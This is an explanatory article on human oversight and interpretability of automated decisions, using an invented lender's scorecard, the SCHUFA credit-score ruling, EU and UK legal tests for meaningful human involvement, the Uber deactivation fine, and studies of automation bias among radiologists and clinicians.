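# Human Oversight and Interpretability of Automated Decisions

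## Two demands made of automated decisions

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that a computer system produces or largely determines, whether or not a human approves it. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about job applicants, and welfare offices about benefits. The system need not use artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that predefined rules can automate a decision without machine learning.

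Lawmakers and regulators make two demands of automated decisions. The first is human oversight, which means that a person monitors the system's decisions and has the knowledge, time and authority to stop or change them. The second is that someone can understand why the system produced one outcome and not another. The most direct way to meet the second demand is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other, though they are easy to mistake for a single safeguard because they often appear in the same paragraph of a law.

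### A lender with a scorecard

Take an invented lender that handles 10,000 loan applications a month. Its software gives every applicant a score:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in job

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender accepts anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, owes €5,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 60 − 15 + 8 = 53, so the lender refuses her.

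Real scorecards have more terms but can have the same structure. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, describes its new score as twelve criteria, each worth a number of points, which anyone can add up to get a total on a scale from 100 to 999. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, the agency introduced it on 17 March 2026, and the previous version used about 250 data points. The older scores are still in use. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25 percent of the companies that used its industry scores use the new one, and the agency expects about half to do so by the end of 2026.

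SCHUFA is the provider here, the party that develops the system or puts it on the market. A bank that uses the score to make decisions is the deployer. The invented lender wrote its own formula, so it is both provider and deployer.

### Scores, recommendations and decisions

The number 53 is a score, an estimate of something about the applicant, in this case how likely she is to repay. If the software then shows a loan officer the word "refuse", that is a recommendation. The decision is the actual refusal of the loan. A lender can automate only the score and leave the rest to its staff, or it can automate every step, including the decision and the letter informing the applicant.

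These are different on paper, but in practice the difference depends on how people use the score. If the officers turn down everyone who scores below 60 without opening the file, the score alone determines the outcome, and the recommendation and the signature add nothing.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU did not accept that this exempted SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that producing a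 score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

They worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the automated decision, the bank would have had to give the applicant information about the logic of a score it had not calculated and could not explain. The agency that calculated the score and understood its logic would not have had to tell her anything.

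Nathan Genicot describes a problem with the ruling in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score may count as a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not if the bank weighs it with other factors. The credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision.

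The EDPS is more cautious about labels. It wants deployers to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendation, though it does not claim that every system that recommends also decides. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but, the EDPS reports, frequently followed the tool. The example illustrates the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It does not show how large that risk is, because the EDPS relies on observers' accounts and gives no rate of agreement between the officers and the tool.

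### Where each demand attaches

Oversight is a property of the decision process. Suppose the invented lender sells its scorecard to a competitor. The formula stays the same, but the competitor may have no loan officers, or its officers' software may not let them accept someone who scores below 60. One would have to look at the staff, their permissions and their working day to discover this, because the formula doesn't include that information.

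That process can take two basic forms. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect by default, but a person can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. At the lender, an officer in the loop would have to release each of the 10,000 results, while with an officer on the loop, letters would go out every evening unless the officer pulled the file.

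A gate guarantees only that somebody acted, though it sounds stricter than a switch. If five officers share the work over twenty working days, each gets 100 files a day, which leaves just under five minutes per file in an eight-hour day. An officer who keeps up by clicking "confirm" every time is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux argue more generally that a well-prepared person at the switch may protect people better than a perfunctory one at the gate. What the law accepts as meaningful human involvement, rather than routine approval, is a separate question.

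Interpretability can be a property of a whole model or of a single decision. The scorecard is interpretable as a whole, since anyone who has the formula can see that each extra thousand euros of debt lowers any applicant's score by three points. A model's size matters as much as its type. A decision tree reaches its output through a chain of if-then questions. *Annexe 2*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes decision trees as highly interpretable, but only if they are small enough for a person to follow the logic from end to end.

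A model is opaque when a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. The usual cause is complexity, but secrecy has the same effect on outsiders. The woman in the SCHUFA case could not follow the calculation, however simple it was, because the agency would not show her the weights.

A single decision can also be understandable when the model is not. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a model that combines 400 inputs in ways its staff cannot trace, but keeps a rule that rejects all applicants under 18 before the model runs. Staff can easily explain why a 17-year-old was rejected. If the model rejects a 40-year-old, they cannot trace the reason, although a separate method might produce some account of it afterwards.

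Putting the two properties together gives four arrangements:

| | Scorecard (interpretable) | 400-input model (opaque) |
|---|---|---|
| With a loan officer who has the knowledge, time and authority to intervene | The officer sees the score of 53, follows the three terms, compares the debt figure with the file and can still accept the applicant. | The officer sees "high risk" and cannot tell why. She reads the payslips, telephones the applicant and can still accept her. |
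| Without a loan officer | The software sends the refusal. Anyone with the formula can recalculate the 53, but nobody is in a position to change the result. | The software sends the refusal. Nobody can tell what produced it, and nobody is in a position to change it. |

The cell that pairs an opaque model with an officer may look suspicious, because she has to oversee a system she does not understand. She can do so if she knows about the applicant. Baum and Laux describe a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, neither of which comes from the software. The officer with the payslips likewise weighs the model's output alongside what she knows about the applicant.

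CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, observes in a review of the research that decision-support systems deliver quick estimates without objective information that would help a person assess them. The EDPS lists access to the information needed to understand and evaluate a system's decisions as a condition of effective oversight. Oversight and interpretability are independent by definition, but in practice an officer may need some understanding of the model to do her job well. Experiments are needed to determine how much that understanding helps her.

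*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, suggests that UK financial firms often keep humans involved in automated decisions without fully understanding the AI they use. Of the AI uses the firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey also found that 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete understanding.

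The regulators repeated the survey in 2026 with 196 firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) recommended actions and left decisions to people, and that only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. If the law firm's percentages are shares of firms in each situation, 77% of firms that had built a system themselves relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% of firms that had bought one.

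On that reading, about three in four firms could draw on a deep understanding of the systems they had built, compared with about one in four for systems they had bought.

These figures are limited because they cover every use of AI, including IT work that affects no customer, and rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also warns against directly comparing the two surveys, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The figures also don't show how many systems fall into each cell of the table. They do suggest that people commonly work alongside models they only partly understand. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participating firms doubted that staff could keep tracing how inputs lead to outputs as models become more complex, and said that AI agents also called into question the role of the human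 in the loop.

### What the demands are for

The two demands serve four purposes: catching errors, giving reasons, letting people contest decisions and assigning responsibility. The first three appear in recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory preamble, which mentions minimising errors, human intervention, an explanation of the decision and the right to challenge it. Article 5(2) covers responsibility.

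Either demand can help catch errors. Suppose the applicant has already repaid €3,000 of the €5,000 debt in her file. With the correct debt she scores 60 − 6 + 8 = 62, and the lender should accept her. She could find the mistake herself if she saw the formula and the figures used in it. An officer who checked the debt with her would also find it, even if the model were opaque. But if the weight of three points per thousand euros of debt is too harsh, the lender will keep refusing people who would have repaid, even if every file is accurate and every officer diligent. To find that error, someone has to examine the formula or compare past scores with actual repayments.

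The demand for reasons is different, because a human signature does not meet it. An officer who confirms an opaque model's refusal can explain why she agreed with it, but not why the model rated the applicant as high risk.

A public formula lets people check how their points add up, but it does not tell them why SCHUFA chose those points or why the lender chose 2, 3 and 4. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score, including one from a person whose rating had dropped to "good" although they could identify no worsening in their finances. The person called the drop neither transparent nor justified. This complaint illustrates the distinction, though a handful of complaints does not show how most people regard the score.

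Contestation is an affected person's challenge to a decision, with a chance of having it changed. The applicant needs to know what to dispute and to reach somebody with the power to change the decision. With the scorecard and no officer, she can prove that her debt figure is wrong but has nobody to take the proof to, while with the opaque model and an officer, she gets a hearing but has to guess what to dispute. The EDPS therefore says that deployers must give people explanations good enough to let them understand, review and challenge a decision, whatever oversight the deployer has arranged.

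A firm can make someone accountable for automated decisions without meeting either demand. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) says that people affected by an AI-supported decision should be able to hold someone accountable for it, and under the GDPR the organisation that controls the data processing is responsible for compliance. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework, but far fewer claimed to understand the technology completely. The EDPS also warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A loan officer with five minutes per file could easily be blamed for a formula she did not write.

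### "Supervised or interpretable"

A rule that high-stakes systems must be "supervised or interpretable" is ambiguous. It may mean that either property is enough, in which case every arrangement in the table would comply except the opaque model without an officer.

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, comes close to this position when he proposes limiting fully automated decisions to interpretable models. He also opposes automating decisions that depend on predicting what people will choose to do, and gives the example of whether an applicant will default on a car loan. He would therefore object to the invented lender's automated decisions even if it published its formula.

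The phrase may also mean that supervision is necessary so that someone can change the outcome, and interpretability so that someone can give the reasons. A lender that owes its applicants both would need both properties, and only the scorecard with an officer has them. If either property is enough, the lender may use an opaque model and a conscientious officer to refuse the applicant with 53 points, and never be able to tell her what counted against her in the model.

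## When a person counts as overseeing a decision

Baum and Laux turn their images of the gate and the switch into definitions that depend only on what would happen without the person. These definitions specify a person's position in a decision process, but not whether she can do anything useful there or whether a regulator would accept her role as real involvement.

### Gates and switches

A person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without her. A person is on the loop if she can change the process itself or its default outcome, which is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in.

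Neither definition depends on how much effort a person makes, so an officer who studies the refusals all day, ready to stop any of them, is still only on the loop.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put both arrangements on a single scale that ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux object that moving from approval to veto is a change of kind, though the scale treats it as one more increment. If the officer goes home early, all the letters still go out at level 6, but none do at level 5.

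One system can use both arrangements. Suppose the lender's officer must approve every loan above €20,000, while decisions on smaller loans go out unless she objects. She is in the loop for the large loans and on the loop for the small ones. A lender that claims to have "a human in the loop" therefore says little unless it specifies which decisions a person must approve.

Baum and Laux also classify the involvement of a person on the loop by its timing. It is synchronous if she watches the system as it runs and can step in before a decision takes effect. It is asynchronous if she reviews the system's work periodically, perhaps from daily logs, and can change only how it treats later applicants. It is anticipatory if she sets limits before the system runs and can adjust them once she has seen their effects. For example, she might forbid the software to refuse anybody because of a debt under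 €500, then later change that threshold. Baum and Laux do not count a design choice as human involvement if nobody can revisit it while the system is in use.

Only synchronous involvement can change the result for a particular applicant. An officer who overturns a refusal and accepts the applicant is as necessary to that outcome as an officer at an approval gate would have been. Asynchronous and anticipatory involvement change the process that other applicants will go through. Baum and Laux suggest that anticipatory control may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

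### Sign-off, a veto window and a weekly audit

The lender handles 500 applications each working day and could involve its five officers in several ways.

The software could hold each result until an officer signs off by clicking "confirm". Baum and Laux explicitly say that this is a gate, even when the click has become routine.

The lender could instead give the officers a veto window, in which the results appear on a screen during the day and the letters go out at six o'clock unless someone pulls them. This is a synchronous switch. If the officers pull 15 of the 500 letters, the other 485 go out exactly as they would have with no officers there. Baum and Laux still don't regard the watching as pointless. If the officers really read the 485, they would have stopped a bad refusal among them, and much of oversight consists of this readiness. But the 485 letters look the same whether or not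 anybody read them, so the lender would need some other record to prove that the officers did.

A weekly audit is harder to classify. If a manager samples fifty refusals on Friday, after the letters have gone out, her involvement is asynchronous. She may find that three points per thousand euros of debt is too harsh and change the weight for next week, but the applicant with 53 points has already been refused. If the lender holds the week's letters until the review is over, Baum and Laux call the arrangement "synchronous with latency", because the manager can still act before the decisions take effect. Yet if no letter can go out until she approves the batch, she seems to be a gate under their own definition. The label should depend on whether the letters would go out anyway if she did not review them.

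Baum and Laux conclude from their definitions that human oversight always belongs on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Such a person stands outside the default process, whereas an officer who signs off on results is part of it. The officer can also be an overseer, but she is then checking a process she helps to run, which invites conflicts of interest and automation bias.

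Whether a person counts as overseeing a decision is partly a matter of definition. A conscientious officer who reads every file before releasing it does what most people want from an overseer, however her role is defined.

When one person must hold both roles, Baum and Laux recommend adding another layer of oversight, such as someone independent who looks at patterns across many decisions. They also suggest designing the software to show the officer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The weekly audit is therefore useful, because although it comes too late to help the individual applicant, it can reveal a badly chosen weight that no officer would notice from one file at a time.

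### What the person needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and identify four conditions, all of which a person must meet to achieve it.

An overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This excludes mere observers and people with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group that had no power to change how it applied the algorithm.

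The overseer also has to know enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Some of this knowledge may be about the world rather than the software, as with the loan officer's payslips. The EDPS describes a case in the Basque Country, where police and later judges have used EPV-R to assess the risk of severe partner violence but reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

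Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. This includes paying attention, so a person's self-control can fail through no fault of their own. They give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job that may be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. A loan officer on her ninetieth file of the day is in a similar position.

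Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. The EDPS illustrates their absence with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. It matched tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding, in theory, to override the system, but management wanted high volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

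When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency in this sense is close to causal power and leaves out attention. The omission matters for someone who reviews a hundred files a day, because she can have a working override button and the authority to press it and still be too tired to notice when she should.

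Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, knowledge and self-control is also morally responsible for what she oversees, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They warn against applying this account directly in law. It is still uncomfortable for deployers, because if the lender gives an officer under five minutes per file and no access to the payslips, she may lack the knowledge to catch an error. She would then be neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for missing the error.

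Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder the four conditions. Some are obvious, such as training and exhaustion, but others can either help or hinder. Making reviewers accountable may keep them attentive, but an officer who must file a report for every override and none for approvals may stop overriding. A recruiter whose job is to pick the strongest candidates may have a conflict if she must also correct the system's unfairness. One remedy they discuss is to show reviewers the system's output only after they have formed their own view.

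Baum and Laux raise a similar worry about a problem that develops gradually. They imagine an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have reshaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override it, but she now partly sees patients as the system does, which makes her a less independent check. None of these definitions can settle how often reviewers catch errors in practice, which is an empirical question.

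The EDPS instead defines good oversight by its results. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.

Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and has full authority, but her overrides grant loans to people who cannot repay them and deny them to people who could. By the EDPS's definition, her involvement is neither meaningful nor effective, because it makes the decisions worse. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation. The legal tests instead concern what the reviewer does and is able to do, and a deployer can pass them without showing that its reviewers improve the decisions.

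Neither approach specifies how effective oversight must be. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately let the threshold depend on context, while Baum and Laux point out that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". Lawmakers have still had to set a threshold.

### The legal tests

Under most of these laws, a decision falls outside the restrictions on automated decisions if a person was sufficiently involved. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, instead requires human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, regardless of the data protection rules.

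| Rule | What it requires of the person | What depends on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Enough involvement that the decision is not based "solely" on automated processing | Without it, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects needs a basis in contract, law or explicit consent | In force; the European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025 |
| AI Act Article 14 (EU) | The ability to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
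| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Without it, the deployer may usually go ahead but owes the affected person safeguards | In force since 5 February 2026; the regulator's guidance is a draft |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Knowing how to interpret and use the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and having authority to make or change the decision | If the reviewer meets all three parts, the technology falls outside the rules | Due January 2027 |

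Two further sets of involvement rules are Colorado's SB 26-189, also due in January 2027, and Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 2026.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Baum and Laux criticise this wording because, read literally, it requires only a human's presence in the process, so a perfunctory check could be enough to avoid the article. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines in 2018. They said that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Baum and Laux's criticism therefore applies more to the article's text than to regulators' interpretation of it.

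The Commission's 2025 proposal would keep the word "solely" but widen one of the exceptions by letting firms treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, October 2026) still described Article 22 as restricting decisions that lack meaningful human involvement.

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to describing the overseer's job. Sterz and colleagues note that its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The abilities it lists cover much of their account. Overriding and stopping the system are forms of causal power, understanding and interpreting it are forms of knowledge, and awareness of automation bias relates to self-control. Nothing in the list concerns what the overseer wants, so staff working to Robodebt's targets could have had every ability on it.

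These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 might not apply to the invented lender, because a three-term formula written by a person may not count as AI, whereas Article 22 is not limited to AI.

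The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act keeps tight conditions for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data, and bars solely automated decisions that rely on a legal ground called "recognised legitimate interest". Otherwise, a firm may automate a significant decision if it tells the affected person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

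Parliament did not define "meaningful", beyond requiring anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It gave the Secretary of State the power to declare, with parliamentary approval, that particular arrangements do or do not qualify, so what counts as meaningful could change without a new Act.

The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This test is close to Baum and Laux's causal definitions, and an approval click would satisfy it. Parliament wrote both tests into one section, which shows that it chose to require more than an opportunity to intervene from banks and employers.

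The regulator has so far set out what more it wanted only in draft guidance, which the ICO published on 31 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May and the ICO indicated that the final version would follow in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected before 2027.

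These tests give lenders an incentive to claim human involvement. An applicant whose file gets meaningful human involvement loses the UK safeguards for automated decisions, because the decision no longer counts as automated. That may be fair if somebody really considered her case. If the lender only claims that somebody did, she loses the safeguards without getting that consideration.

### Why an approval click can fail

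*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the main part of the ICO's draft, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

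The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. It says occasional spot checks are insufficient because they would leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

A click can satisfy the causal definition while meeting almost none of these requirements. A lender's officer who confirms a hundred refusals in ten minutes is in the loop, because no letter goes out without her, and she may even have the authority to change every result. But at six seconds per file she cannot have assessed anything or weighed the applicant's data, so the lender has made a hundred solely automated decisions.

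Most of the employers the ICO spoke to about recruitment thought that their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. The ICO concluded that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. She has been trained to review everyone, but she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though she clicked on each one.

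Two candidates for the same job can have different legal positions. A person weighed the successful candidate's score and answers, while the rejected candidate may have been judged on the score alone. The employer then has to make sure a person is really involved in deciding on every candidate, or provide the safeguards for automated decisions. The statement that "a manager makes all final decisions" would be true in both cases, so it wouldn't establish whether a person was really involved in either.

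Under the ICO's draft, the lender's weekly audit doesn't count as meaningful oversight of any letter that has already gone out. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* notes that the ICO's advertising report also indicated that meaningful oversight takes more than reviewing a campaign's results afterwards.

The veto window is less clear. If the officers pull 15 files and never open the other 485, those 485 decisions are solely automated. If they read all 500 properly and leave 485 alone because they agree with the decisions, they are still only a switch, since the letters would have gone out without them. But they have assessed each case in time to change the outcome. The draft does not require a gate, so this arrangement could pass even though the hundred clicks fail. A lender can therefore probably infer very little about its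 legal position from the causal label.

The draft also narrows what counts as a decision. If a person sets a simple rule and the software only applies it, the ICO treats the decision as the person's. Its example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The lender's ban on applicants under 18 might count as a person's decision in this sense, because the rule involves no evaluation of the individual. The scorecard probably would not, because it combines several facts about an applicant into a judgement of how risky she is.

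One of the five criteria depends on interpretability, because it requires the reviewer to understand the system's "logic". A reviewer will struggle to do this with the 400-input model, however carefully she reads the payslips. The ICO adds that profiling is often so complex that reviewers find it difficult to explain or challenge the outcome fully. California's test is easier to meet on this point, because the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, but not necessarily how the model produced it. If the ICO keeps its wording, a UK deployer with an opaque model may find it hard to show that any reviewer was meaningfully involved.

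### SCHUFA and the bank's signature

The SCHUFA case of 2023 shows that whether a person counts as overseeing a decision can depend on where one draws the boundary of the process. Suppose a clerk at the bank had to sign every refusal. The clerk is a gate if the process is the bank's handling of the application, but has no part in the process if it is SCHUFA's production of the score. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their definitions help frame the question of whether a score counts as a decision but do not settle it.

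The CJEU treated a credit score as the decision itself where a lender draws strongly on it, so a clerk who signs afterwards is too late to add human involvement to that decision. The clerk could make a difference only by weighing enough other information that the lender no longer drew strongly on the score.

The CJEU set no numerical threshold for "strongly". Refusing almost all low-score cases, as the bank did, is good reason for suspicion but not conclusive. If clerks follow a score in 97 of 100 cases, they may be accepting it without checking, or they may have checked every file and found the score right 97 times. To tell which, it would help to know how long they spent, which documents they opened and why they overrode the score in the other three cases.

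It would also help to look at high and low scores separately. The ICO's recruitment manager used real judgement on the green candidates, and averaging across all candidates would have hidden what happened to the red ones. A bank could likewise deliberate at length over applicants with good scores while deciding the rest on the score alone.

### Uber's automated deactivations

In the Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that no human was involved in the decision and fined the company €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarised the AP's ruling on 8 October 2026. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group, the Ligue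 des droits de l'Homme, took to the French regulator. The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the low reviews persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers had no income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

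A driver who is temporarily deactivated for a week loses a week's income, even if he gets his account back. The suspension is therefore a decision in itself, though a company might argue that it is only a holding measure and that the real decision comes later, when somebody looks at the account. For that week, a reviewer who arrives after the suspension is like the manager with the Friday audit, who can put things right for the future but was not involved when the decision took effect.

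Having an employee confirm each deactivation would not necessarily have solved Uber's problem. Under the 2018 guidelines, the employee would also have needed the authority and competence to keep a driver's account open, and would have had to use real judgement about whether to do so.

The fine also covers the AP's finding that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, so its size is a poor measure of the penalty for leaving humans out. The AP says Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling on whether the deactivations were unlawful.

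## How often human reviewers correct a system's errors

Reviewers who can correct a system's errors can also introduce new ones. Suppose the invented lender's software gets 500 of its 10,000 monthly applications wrong, by refusing people who would repay or accepting people who won't. The officers review every file and correct 40% of the wrong decisions, which leaves 300. They also overturn 1% of the 9,500 right decisions, which adds 95 errors and brings the month's total to 395.

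If the same officers overturn 3% of the correct decisions, they add 285 errors, for a total of 585 that month. The lender would have made fewer errors by sending the letters without review.

### The break-even point

Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and f the share of right outputs that reviewers spoil. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

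e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than e, which is the same as requiring

h / f > (1 − e) / e

At the lender, e is 5%, so the right-hand side is 95 / 5 = 19. The officers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If they catch 40% of the errors, their review reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the right decisions.

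The required ratio rises as the system becomes more accurate. If the lender improves its software until it gets only 100 applications wrong, the ratio rises to 99. Officers who still correct 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions would leave 60 errors and add 99, so their review would now increase the total from 100 to 159.

The lender could instead send its officers only the software's 1,000 least certain decisions. Suppose these contain 300 of the 500 errors. Three in ten of the decisions the officers review are now wrong, so their review reduces errors if they are more than about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. With h at 40% and f at 3%, they would correct 120 errors and add 21. That leaves 401 errors, close to what the more careful officers achieved by reading everything, and the officers would have 48 minutes per file instead of five.

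Of those 401 errors, 200 are in the 9,000 files that nobody reads because the software was confident about them. The calculation also assumes that errors are more common in the files the software rates as uncertain, but the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities. If the 1,000 uncertain files contained only 100 errors, the same officers would leave 487 errors overall, and their review would barely reduce the total.

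The formula weights all errors equally, although a bad loan harms the lender and a wrong refusal harms the applicant. A lender could calculate h and f separately for acceptances and refusals. Either way, it needs both numbers, but experiments often report only one or a mixture of the two.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Medical experiments can measure both numbers because the researchers know the correct answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks, and then assigned their own. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all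 correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is h. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives f, which is about 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and 18% for the very experienced ones. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, h has to be at least 2.3 times f for the radiologists to improve on the suggestions. The very experienced group barely meets this threshold with a ratio of 2.6, and the other two groups have ratios of 1.3 and 1.0. If these rates applied to all 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 15 wrong and the very experienced ones between 11 and 12, compared with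 12 if they accepted every suggestion.

These figures don't predict what happens in a hospital. A system that is wrong 30% of the time is unusually bad, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged the radiologists to trust it. The gap between the two columns also overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because a right suggestion can help a radiologist who would otherwise have made a mistake. Measuring the harm alone requires comparing these results with those of people who saw no suggestion.

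In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues studied clinicians choosing treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, some of whom saw a machine-learning system's recommendations. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, the CNIL's review of the research, reports that clinicians with and without the recommendations performed about equally well overall, and that both groups did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, the clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who decided unaided. The recommendations evidently helped in some cases and harmed in others, which could not be seen from overall accuracy alone.

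Later experiments also found automation bias, though not in everyone. In 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported a test in which nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 ratings, so the unchanged figure for the most experienced readers is weak evidence that experience gives full protection.

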